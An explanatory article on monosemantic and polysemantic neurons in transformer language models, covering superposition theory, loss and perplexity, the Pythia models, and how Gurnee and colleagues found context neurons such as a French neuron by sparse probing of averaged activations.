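# Monosemantic neurons in language models and the effect of ablating them on loss

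## Neurons, features and loss in a language model

A monosemantic neuron is a unit in a neural network that activates for exactly one feature of the input. A feature here is a property most people would recognise, such as the text being in French. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they activate for several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Monosemantic neurons interest researchers because a person can interpret each one on its own. To learn whether such a neuron matters to the model, researchers ablate it by overwriting its output with an uninformative value, then measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

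*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of monosemantic neurons in language models and the effect of ablating them. The researchers searched seven models for neurons tied to any of more than 100 features, and ablated some of the neurons they found.

### Tokens, predictions and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The division can look arbitrary. For example, "Harvard" is a single token when a space precedes it but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". Given a sequence of tokens, the model predicts the next one by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers in its matrices) to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next.

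The models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their architecture as a sequence of simple parts. An embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A series of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, then processes the vectors. An unembedding turns each final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

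The residual stream connects these parts. At each token position, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call reading, and adds its result back through another, which they call writing. A later layer can remove information from the stream only by adding the negative of the vector that encodes it.

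Attention layers move information from one token position to another, while MLP layers process each position separately. This matters for features that describe a whole passage, such as "this text is French". The token "Die", for example, occurs in both English and German, and an MLP neuron can distinguish the two uses only if attention has already brought information about the earlier tokens to that position.

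### One neuron, step by step

A transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard model. Each neuron has a list of input weights, a list of output weights and a bias, which is a fixed number that shifts the neuron's threshold. Both lists are as long as the residual stream is wide.

1. It reads. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, multiplies each coordinate by the matching input weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result is a single number, which is large when the stream points in the direction of the input weights.
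2. It applies a nonlinearity. In the Pythia models, which Gurnee and colleagues studied, this is the GELU function. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero: an input of 2 gives about 1.95, and an input of −3 gives about −0.004. The output of this step is the neuron's activation.
3. It writes. The model multiplies the neuron's output weights by the activation and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream.

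For neuron $i$, with input weights $w_i$, bias $b_i$, output weights $v_i$ and rescaled residual stream $x$, the activation is

$$a_i = \mathrm{GELU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

and the output of the whole layer is the sum of what its neurons write, plus a constant vector:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i + b_{\text{out}}$$

The same computation is usually written with matrices, as $W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$. The rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ are the neurons' input weights and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are their output weights.

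The second formula shows that a neuron's output always has the same direction, and only the amount varies from token to token. Multiplying the output weights by the unembedding matrix therefore gives the neuron's direct contribution to each logit, although later layers also receive the neuron's output and may use it.

Some papers use "neuron" for any coordinate of any vector in the network. Gurnee and colleagues use it only for the values just after the nonlinearity of an MLP layer, a distinction that has a mathematical basis. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) and *Emergent Specialization* (2025) place neuron activations at the same point.

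### Why a single neuron might carry meaning

The numbers in a vector depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes the network uses. One way to check is to rotate the axes and see whether the rest of the network can compensate.

The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's predictions. Suppose someone multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation $R$, and applies the reverse rotation in every matrix that reads from it. The two rotations cancel at each read, so the predictions stay the same. (The rescaling step depends slightly on the axes, but researchers can replace it with a version that does not.) Since all the coordinates can change without affecting the predictions, the architecture gives no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean anything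 in particular.

The activations inside the MLP layer can't be rotated freely, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. Rotating before it and rotating back afterwards does not give the original result. For example, consider two neurons and the simpler function ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Applied to the pair (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the result depends on the choice of axes.

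Features may align with individual neurons because a feature with its own neuron has its own threshold and can vary independently, while features that share a neuron interfere with one another. This makes single neurons reasonable candidates for carrying meaning, but it does not guarantee that they do. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had the same theoretical reasons for optimism but found MLP neurons much harder to interpret than they had hoped.

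Gurnee and colleagues tested whether single neurons predict features better than random mixtures of neurons do, using 21 compound words such as "social security". They used individual neurons from a layer, one at a time, to predict whether the compound was present, then did the same with random mixtures of those neurons' activations. The best 50 neurons predicted better than the best 50 mixtures. The task was easy, since the classifier only had to separate the compound from pairs that shared one of its words. The result establishes that the neuron axes are better than arbitrary ones, which is a much weaker claim than that each neuron has one meaning.

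The theory fits the residual stream of trained models less well. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found extreme values concentrated in particular coordinates, typically 20 to 60 out of 1,280 in a layer. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should be spread over many coordinates. Yet a version trained with random rotations between its layers performed essentially as well, so the model did not need these axes. They tentatively attributed the pattern to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights in training, because it scales each weight's update separately.

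Newer work supports the same conclusion, though the effect is small. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used 627 sentences to match the hidden-state coordinates of Pythia-160M with those of other language models. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models, but they fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper, places privileged axes in the MLP and attention branches of a transformer, not in the residual stream. The two results are hard to reconcile fully unless the small alignment that de Varda and colleagues measured comes from something outside the theory, such as the training algorithm. MLP activations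 remain the better-motivated place to start looking for meaningful single units.

### Loss and perplexity

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its natural logarithm and reverse the sign. The loss is the average over all $T$ predicted tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

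Loss is measured in nats, the unit that comes from using the natural logarithm. A perfect model would have a loss of 0, and a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. The 200-million-parameter model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied had a test loss of about 3.02.

Some papers report perplexity instead, which contains the same information on a different scale:

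$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L} \qquad\qquad L = \ln(\text{perplexity})$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The same damage looks larger when measured in perplexity than in loss. If a loss of 3.00 nats rises by 8%, to 3.24, perplexity rises by 27%, from about 20.1 to 25.5. If the loss rises by 0.2%, to 3.006, perplexity rises only from 20.1 to 20.2. Adding $\Delta$ nats to the loss multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta}$, whatever the starting loss, but the effect of a percentage rise depends on where the loss started. An 8% rise from 2.00 nats, for example, raises perplexity by only 17%. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the starting loss.

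Neither measure allows a direct comparison between models that split text into tokens differently, since a model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions. For this reason, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, prefer bits per byte, which is the loss multiplied by the number of tokens per byte of text and divided by $\ln 2$. Their corpus has 0.293 GPT-2 tokens per byte, so a loss of 3.00 nats corresponds to about 1.27 bits per byte. Texts also differ in how predictable they are, so comparing raw loss on French with raw loss on computer code is uninformative. Ablation experiments avoid both problems by running the same model on the same text twice, with and without the neuron.

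### The Pythia models and the Pile

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of language models built for research of this kind, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained twice, once on the full training corpus and once on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. Every model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Within each version of the family, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, which makes a difference between two sizes easier to attribute to size. The researchers also published 154 checkpoints (saved states from successive points in training) for each model.

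Gurnee and colleagues used the seven smaller sizes. Each MLP layer in these models has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, and multiplying by the number of layers gives the total:

| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
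| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

The smallest model has about twelve thousand neurons and the largest has over half a million, which matters when comparing the effect of removing a single neuron. In each Pythia block, the attention and MLP layers run side by side on the same input, so neurons in the first block depend only on the current token and cannot detect context. Gurnee and colleagues used an early release of the models, which EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has since updated. Even the largest model in their study was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023.

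The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, an 825 GiB corpus of mostly English text that Gao and colleagues assembled from 22 sources. It includes web pages, medical papers, books, source code from GitHub and background sections of US patents. One component, EuroParl, contains proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages but makes up only 0.73% of the corpus by weight. The web component, OpenWebText2, also contains some non-English text. French is therefore a small part of the training data.

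The division into sources helps researchers find neurons because it labels the text with little extra work. A researcher who takes passages from EuroParl, GitHub or the patent collection already knows the language or origin of each. Researchers can also measure loss separately for each type of text, which shows changes that an overall average can hide. If French made up 1% of the tokens in a test set and an ablation raised the loss only on French, by 0.24 nats, the loss on the whole set would rise by only 0.0024 nats.

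Recording a neuron's activations on labelled text helps identify what it responds to, and measuring the loss after ablating it tests whether the model's predictions depend on it. Neither result determines the other, because a neuron's input weights and nonlinearity determine when it activates, while its effect on predictions depends on its output weights and the rest of the network. A neuron might activate only on French text, yet the model might predict French equally well without it, either because the neuron writes so little to the residual stream or because other neurons supply the same information. Conversely, the model's predictions might depend heavily on a neuron with no recognisable pattern of activation.

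## What it means for a neuron to be monosemantic

Under Gurnee and colleagues' strict definition, a monosemantic neuron activates if and only if a certain feature is present. A neuron for French must be active on all French text and inactive on all other text. Recall, the share of French tokens on which the neuron is active, measures the first condition. Precision measures the second, and is the share of French tokens among all those on which the neuron is active.

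A neuron can meet one condition and fail the other. In Pythia 6.9B, neuron 8915 of layer 8 activates on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Neuron 7566 of layer 9 activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs. Both neurons activate in a regular pattern, but neither pattern matches a standard grammatical category. Gurnee and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a model categorizes language as people do.

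Applying the definition also means deciding what counts as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three possibilities:

- Any function of the input is a feature. This makes the definition empty, because a neuron's activation is itself a function of the input, and so every neuron would be monosemantic.
- A feature is a property that people can understand. This excludes properties that a model has discovered and nobody has yet recognised, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold.
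- A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues preferred this option, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

The third option's circularity is a bigger problem here because that option defines features in terms of monosemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues use the second option. In their review of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) also describe features as interpretable properties and formally treat them as directions in activation space. A direction here is a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons of a layer.

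### Related terms

Several terms sound alike but apply to different things:

| Term | Applies to | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | One neuron | Active if and only if one feature is present | Active on French text and nothing else |
| Polysemantic | One neuron | Active for several unrelated features | Active for dice and for poetry |
| Faceted | One neuron | Active for several things with a shared meaning | Active for knives, forks and spoons |
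| Distributed representation | One feature | The model represents it with a combination of neurons | Three neurons that together indicate "social security" |
| Superposition | A whole layer or vector | More features than dimensions | 10,000 features in 2,048 neurons |

The line between faceted and polysemantic neurons is subjective. To look for polysemanticity, researchers can collect the texts that activate a neuron strongly and group them by similarity. A cutlery neuron would produce separate groups for knives, forks and spoons, just as a polysemantic neuron would for dice and poetry. Someone must then judge whether the groups share a meaning. If "cutlery" counts as one feature, the neuron is monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues have no formal test for making this judgment and leave it to future work.

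Polysemantic neurons and distributed representations can also occur separately. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Every neuron is polysemantic, even though only one neuron represents each feature. Since a passage is rarely both code and romance, later layers could use other information about the context to distinguish the two features.

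### Why superposition implies polysemanticity

If a layer with $n$ neurons represents $m$ features, where $m$ is greater than $n$, and each feature activates at least one neuron, then at least one neuron must respond to two or more features. Such a neuron is polysemantic unless its features are related. On average, each neuron responds to at least $m/n$ features. If a layer of Pythia 70M represented 10,000 features with its 2,048 neurons, the average would be at least about 4.9.

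A layer with superposition can still contain some monosemantic neurons, because features need not be spread evenly across neurons. In a layer with 2,048 neurons and 10,000 features, for example, 1,000 neurons could have one feature each while the other 1,048 shared the remaining 9,000.

Gurnee and colleagues think it evident that real models represent more features than they have neurons. They offer people's names as an example, since GPT-3 has roughly 5 million neurons and probably has information about more people than that. This is a plausibility argument for an empirical claim, since nobody has counted the features.

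Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons might represent two features, where feature A adds 0.8 to the first neuron's input and 0.6 to the second's, while feature B adds −0.6 and 0.8. There are as many dimensions as features, and the two features' directions are at right angles, so each feature can vary without disturbing the other. The second neuron is still polysemantic because it receives a positive input from both. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) list this kind of rotation as a separate cause of polysemanticity in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*.

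Training can also produce polysemantic neurons when there are neurons to spare. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks to recover 512 artificial features from a compressed input. Because they had made the features themselves, they could present each one alone and score every neuron:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{activation of neuron } i \text{ for its strongest feature}}{\text{sum of its positive activations over all features}}$$

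A neuron counted as monosemantic if its score exceeded 0.999. Networks with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, ranged from mostly polysemantic to mostly monosemantic depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but their losses were indistinguishable. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. A shortage of neurons therefore can't explain all the polysemanticity in these networks, although their inputs compressed the 512 features into 64 dimensions. Nobody can compute this score for a language model, because it requires a complete list of the model's features.

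### Hard cases

The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues examined also activates in English text, on French names and other tokens closely linked to France. Strictly, this breaks the "only if" condition. Relabelling the feature as "associated with France" would remove the exception, but a researcher who relabels after every exception can never discover that a neuron is polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues keep the original label and treat the exceptions as minor departures from the neuron's main role.

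Many of their code neurons fail the "if" condition instead, because they are inactive inside comments. A comment is part of a source file, but its text is usually ordinary English, so these neurons may respond to code in a narrower sense than the file's label implies.

Some labels are entirely wrong. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that distinguish the names of athletes in different sports. They computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary and found that most of the neurons responded to anything connected with their sport, but the apparent ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada instead.

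Larger models may also split one feature into several. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. The small model's neuron is monosemantic if capital letters count as one feature, but not if the real features are the three finer categories, which have little in common besides their appearance. Whether the neuron counts as monosemantic therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the input, and the right division can't be determined from the small model alone.

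Another case concerns neurons that respond to several concepts at different strengths. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic if its activation ranges are clearly separate. For example, a neuron might output values around 2 for sports news and around 5 for business news. Their score for $k$ concepts compares the neuron's distribution of activations on each concept, $f_i$, with the average of those distributions, $M$:

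$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the neuron behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the ranges never overlap.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts, such as sports and business, is polysemantic under the strict definition even if it scores 1. The score measures how well an observer could use the neuron's output to tell those concepts apart. Ablating the neuron by setting it to zero would remove its signal for all of them, whatever its score. Fereidouni and colleagues also use "neuron" for coordinates of a layer's hidden state, so their results do not directly describe MLP neurons.

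### Why proof is out of reach

A neuron that has passed every check might still respond to a second feature too rare to appear in the sample. If a researcher examines $N$ independently chosen tokens and finds no exception, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of exceptions is about $3/N$. For 300 million tokens, that is one exception per 100 million. A feature that appeared at that rate would occur about 3,000 times in Pythia's 300 billion training tokens. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the true limit is higher.

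Gurnee and colleagues first recorded the activations of neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M (70M.L1.N111) on 300 million tokens of test data. When they ran the model on 10 billion tokens of training data, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". They already knew that this neuron was polysemantic, but a larger dataset could also reveal that a neuron that had looked monosemantic responds to something else.

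Summary statistics can hide even fairly common exceptions. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet paper titles made up less than half of its activations by raw count. Most of the rest were section titles, which were too rare among the random comparison tokens to lower the score much.

Gurnee and colleagues describe their context neurons as apparently monosemantic and say that proof is extremely difficult. For a French neuron, it would require an exact definition of French and a search of billions of tokens to check that the neuron implements it. They recommend looking at the neuron's strongest activations in collections of text where French should be rare, which can reveal exceptions but can't prove that there are none.

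### Which features should get their own neuron

Theory offers a different approach, which is to ask when a dedicated neuron would lower a model's loss. Elhage and colleagues studied this with a toy model that compresses $n$ artificial features into $m$ dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The vector $x$ contains the feature values, $W$ compresses them, and $W^\top$ expands them. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by that feature's importance.

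With five features and two dimensions, the model stored more features when they were active less often. When every feature was always active, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Without the ReLU, the loss has roughly this form:

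$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. The first sum falls as the model represents more features. The second is interference, the error that arises when directions overlap and one feature looks like a weak version of another. In this linear model, adding a feature beyond the number of dimensions never lowers the first sum by more than it raises the second. The ReLU changes this tradeoff because it removes negative values.

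In the smallest case, a model stores two features in a single dimension with opposite signs, so that $W = [1, -1]$, and the biases are zero. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the stored number is 1 and the model recovers (1, 0) exactly. If only the second is active, with value 1, the stored number is −1 and the model recovers (0, 1). If both have the value 1, they cancel and the model outputs (0, 0).

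If each feature is active with probability $p$, and the first has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, the average loss from storing both in one dimension is $(1+I)p^2/6$. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of $Ip/3$, and dropping the first gives $p/3$. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, storing both is better only when $p$ is below about 0.18. Above that, the loss is lower if the model drops the second feature and gives the first the dimension to itself. If the second feature is ten times as important, the threshold is the same, but above it the model should drop the first feature instead.

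Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each setting of importance and rarity, and found sharp boundaries between the settings where models dropped the extra feature, those where it shared a dimension, and those where it had a dimension of its own.

Scherlis and colleagues turned this into a general theory of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature uses:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

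A feature whose direction doesn't overlap with any other feature's has a capacity of 1, and two features that point in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. When the loss is at its minimum, a small increase in capacity would reduce it by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions with others. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount as the feature nears full capacity. It gets no capacity if even the first small increase from zero would reduce the loss by less.

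In their own toy model, which computes a weighted sum of squared features, a feature of importance $v$ has its own dimension if $v > \lambda$, and the model drops it if $v < 2\lambda/(k-1)$. Between these thresholds, it shares a dimension with other features. Here $\lambda$ reflects how strongly features compete for space, and $k$ is the feature's kurtosis, which is high when the feature is usually zero and occasionally large. A feature that is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes one of two opposite values has a kurtosis of 100, so it shares if its importance is between about $0.02\lambda$ and $\lambda$. When $k$ is 3 or less, no feature shares.

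In this theory, a feature that is important enough also gets its own dimension, regardless of kurtosis. If $D$ dimensions represent that feature and $N-1$ others that are equally important to one another, it must be at least $(N-1)/(D-1)$ times as important as each of the others. With 10,000 features and 2,048 dimensions, that is about 4.9 times.

These results concern dimensions, which are not the same as neurons. Rotating the compressed vector changes nothing in either toy model, so a feature's own dimension could point in any direction relative to the axes. Predicting monosemantic neurons requires a separate argument that a nonlinearity encourages features to line up with neurons. An MLP layer also computes new features while storing existing ones, and Gurnee and colleagues note that researchers understand interference less well during computation than during storage.

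Researchers still use the 2022 toy model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats interference as the distortion that comes with storing more features in a network, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlap between directions as the harmful kind. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider interference in a model's weights a central obstacle to explaining the model's overall behaviour, beyond single examples.

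### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Interference takes two forms, and they differ in how hard they are to correct. Suppose that features A and B are each either present at strength 1 or absent, and that their directions overlap by 0.3. A later neuron that tries to read A receives these values:

| Features present | Reading for A | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0 |
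| A only | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.3 | 1 |

Alternating interference occurs when only one feature is present, and the model must distinguish 0.3 from 1. A neuron with a negative bias can do this because its output stays near zero until the input passes a threshold. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are present, and the model must treat 1.3 the same as 1. This is harder for GELU because its output keeps growing with its input.

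If two features are each present independently with probability $p$, both are present with probability $p^2$ and exactly one with probability $2p(1-p)$. Making the features ten times rarer therefore cuts simultaneous interference a hundredfold, but cuts alternating interference, and the benefit of representing the features at all, only about tenfold. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference largely determines whether features share neurons. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that in toy models, features that always occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

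### Compound words and contexts

Short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, are an extreme case of features that never occur together. Only one pair of tokens can end at any position in a text, so "social security" and "prime factors" can't interfere with each other by both occurring at the same token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows 2.5 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron.

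An n-gram is also easy to detect cleanly. Once attention has brought information about the previous token to the current position, a neuron can add a signal for "social" to a signal for "security" and subtract a threshold that only the sum exceeds. The neuron then responds much more strongly to the full phrase than to either word alone.

For each of 21 compound words, Gurnee and colleagues compared 2,000 sequences ending in the full phrase with 8,000 ending in word pairs that shared one of its words. Many individual neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons activated for many unrelated n-grams. Neuron 70M.L1.N111, for example, responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

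Combining neurons resolves much of the ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all activate for "social security". Each also activates for other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other combination of tokens they observed. The model can therefore identify the phrase even though each neuron is polysemantic, because the feature is distributed across them.

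Detecting n-grams in superposition should require large input weights and large negative biases, so that a neuron stays inactive until several signals coincide. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias and found this pattern to be much stronger in the early layers. They take this as indirect evidence that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

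Gurnee and colleagues expected context features, such as "this text is French", to be good candidates for monosemantic neurons because they differ from n-grams in several ways. A context feature affects predictions throughout a passage, so it is likely to be important. It can occur together with many other features, such as the topic, so several features could interfere with it at once. It may also be a matter of degree for the model, which has to add up many small pieces of evidence, so a weak but genuine signal for French could look like interference from another feature. The researchers found neurons that are active almost exclusively in one context.

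The theory does not make this outcome certain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that even an important feature could share a neuron with a rare one without hurting the model much, if the two almost never occur together. For example, a French neuron might also respond to some unusual string in computer code. Sampling is likely to miss a second feature this rare, and the theory gives no reason to rule it out.

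### How common monosemantic neurons are

Estimates of how many neurons are monosemantic depend heavily on the test. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had the impression that neurons with one clean meaning were rare in large language models. *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, an undated project report by Huang, describes how human raters judged neurons in an earlier study of an architecture built to encourage monosemanticity. The raters saw only a small sample of text and marked a neuron as monosemantic if they could attribute 80% of its activations to one concept.

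In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the process. They showed GPT-4 examples of text with a neuron's activations and had it write a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and the explanation score measured how closely these predictions matched the real values. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

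That figure is not a count of monosemantic neurons, because a polysemantic neuron could score well with an explanation such as "dice or poetry", and a monosemantic neuron could score badly if GPT-4 failed to recognise its feature when writing the explanation.

Huang treated monosemanticity as a matter of degree after finding that promising neurons in GPT-2 small still occasionally activated on unrelated tokens. He selected the ten neurons whose activations correlated best with the presence of a preposition, then tested whether they carried any other information. At each position, he replaced the neuron's input with one from another text, which was either random or matched so that both texts or neither had a preposition there. If a neuron only distinguishes prepositions from other words, the matched replacement should leave the model's predictions unchanged.

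Across 10,000 samples of nine tokens each, the effect on loss was inconsistent, and for two neurons the random replacement lowered the loss. Huang then used KL divergence to measure how much the model's whole distribution of predictions changed. The matched replacement changed the predictions less than the random one for all ten neurons. Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it can miss or misrepresent other changes in the predictions. The sample was too small to show whether the measure ranks neurons reliably.

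The 2026 measurements by Fereidouni and colleagues cover newer models, including Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. For each concept in a dataset, they listed the 80 hidden-state coordinates with the highest average activation, then calculated what share of all the listed coordinates appeared on every concept's list. The overlap was about 38% for four parts of speech and nearly 9% for 14 categories of encyclopedia article. A coordinate with high activation on all text would also appear on every list, so overlap does not necessarily mean that a coordinate responds to each concept.

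The separability score described earlier avoids this problem, since a coordinate that behaves the same on every concept scores 0. In Gemma-2-2B, the average score ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 across five datasets. Fereidouni and colleagues also scored the units of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that convert a model's activations into a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. The averages for these units ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, and the larger autoencoder scored higher on every dataset. But about 18% of the top units in the smaller autoencoder were common to all four parts of speech.

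These averages don't show how many units are monosemantic, and they cover only the concepts in each dataset. A coordinate that separates four news topics perfectly could also respond to many other features that the dataset does not label.

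## Finding candidate neurons by averaging activations over long sequences

Whether a text is in French is a property of the whole text, and single tokens often give no clue to it. Researchers can easily label a passage by its language, but a neuron produces one activation per token, so a passage of 512 tokens has 512 activations and only one label. To compare the two, researchers first aggregate the activations into a single number per passage.

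Researchers could instead give every token the label of its passage and test a random sample of tokens. As Gurnee and colleagues note, this works if a French neuron is active on every French token. But the neuron might be active only on some of them, such as the last token of each word, and researchers can't know which in advance. Averaging over the passage finds the neuron in both cases, as long as it is more active in French overall.

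### The procedure

For natural languages, Gurnee and colleagues used 28,084 512-token passages from EuroParl, in Swedish, Portuguese, German, English, French, Spanish, Greek, Italian and Dutch. Many of the documents were much longer, so the researchers took a continuous stretch from a random place in each one. This also reduced the chance that the opening of a document would reveal the speaker's country.

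The search for a French neuron has five steps:

1. Run the model on every passage and record the activation of every neuron at every token.
2. Average each neuron's activations over the passage, leaving out padding (filler tokens that bring short passages up to the standard length). The paper's token counts work out at 511 per passage, so padding hardly matters here.
3. For each neuron, subtract its average over the other passages from its average over the French ones. In each layer, keep the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences.
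4. Train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict from one neuron's averages whether a passage is French.
5. Test the probe on passages that it did not see in training.

If $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at token $t$, its average over a passage $s$ of $T$ tokens is

$$\bar a_i(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}$$

and the probe is a logistic regression with two adjustable numbers, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

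$$P(\text{French} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta\,\bar a_i(s) + \gamma)}}$$

A probe on a single neuron uses a threshold and labels every passage whose average activation is above it as French (or below it, if the neuron is less active in French). This is a sparse probe, which may use at most $k$ neurons, with $k = 1$. The restriction matters because a probe with access to thousands of neurons could detect French by combining many weak signals, while a probe with one neuron can succeed only if that neuron's averages already separate the passages.

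Gurnee and colleagues measure success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here precision and recall are calculated over passages instead of tokens. About one passage in nine is French, so a classifier that labelled every passage as French would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.11 and an F1 score of 0.20. In training, the researchers gave the two classes equal total weight, so each French passage counted about eight times as much as each non-French passage.

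They used the same procedure for two other kinds of context:

| Context | Passages | Where the labels come from | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 28,084 | EuroParl | The nine languages above |
| Programming language | 5,397 | Software that identifies code | Python, XML, Java, C++, HTML, C, Go, PHP, JavaScript |
| Source of the text | 8,413 | Component of the Pile | GitHub, medical abstracts, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, court opinions, Hacker News, scientific preprints, Enron emails, US patents |

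The programming data needed more cleaning. Gurnee and colleagues kept only files whose language the software identified with more than 90% confidence. They also excluded the first 50 tokens of each passage from the average, because files often begin with a licence or copyright notice in ordinary English. This helped little with HTML and XML, which contain plain text throughout, and the probes were least accurate on these two.

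The labels in the third dataset are the hardest to interpret. US patents differ from Wikipedia articles in subject, layout and phrasing, and a neuron that separates them might respond to any of these.

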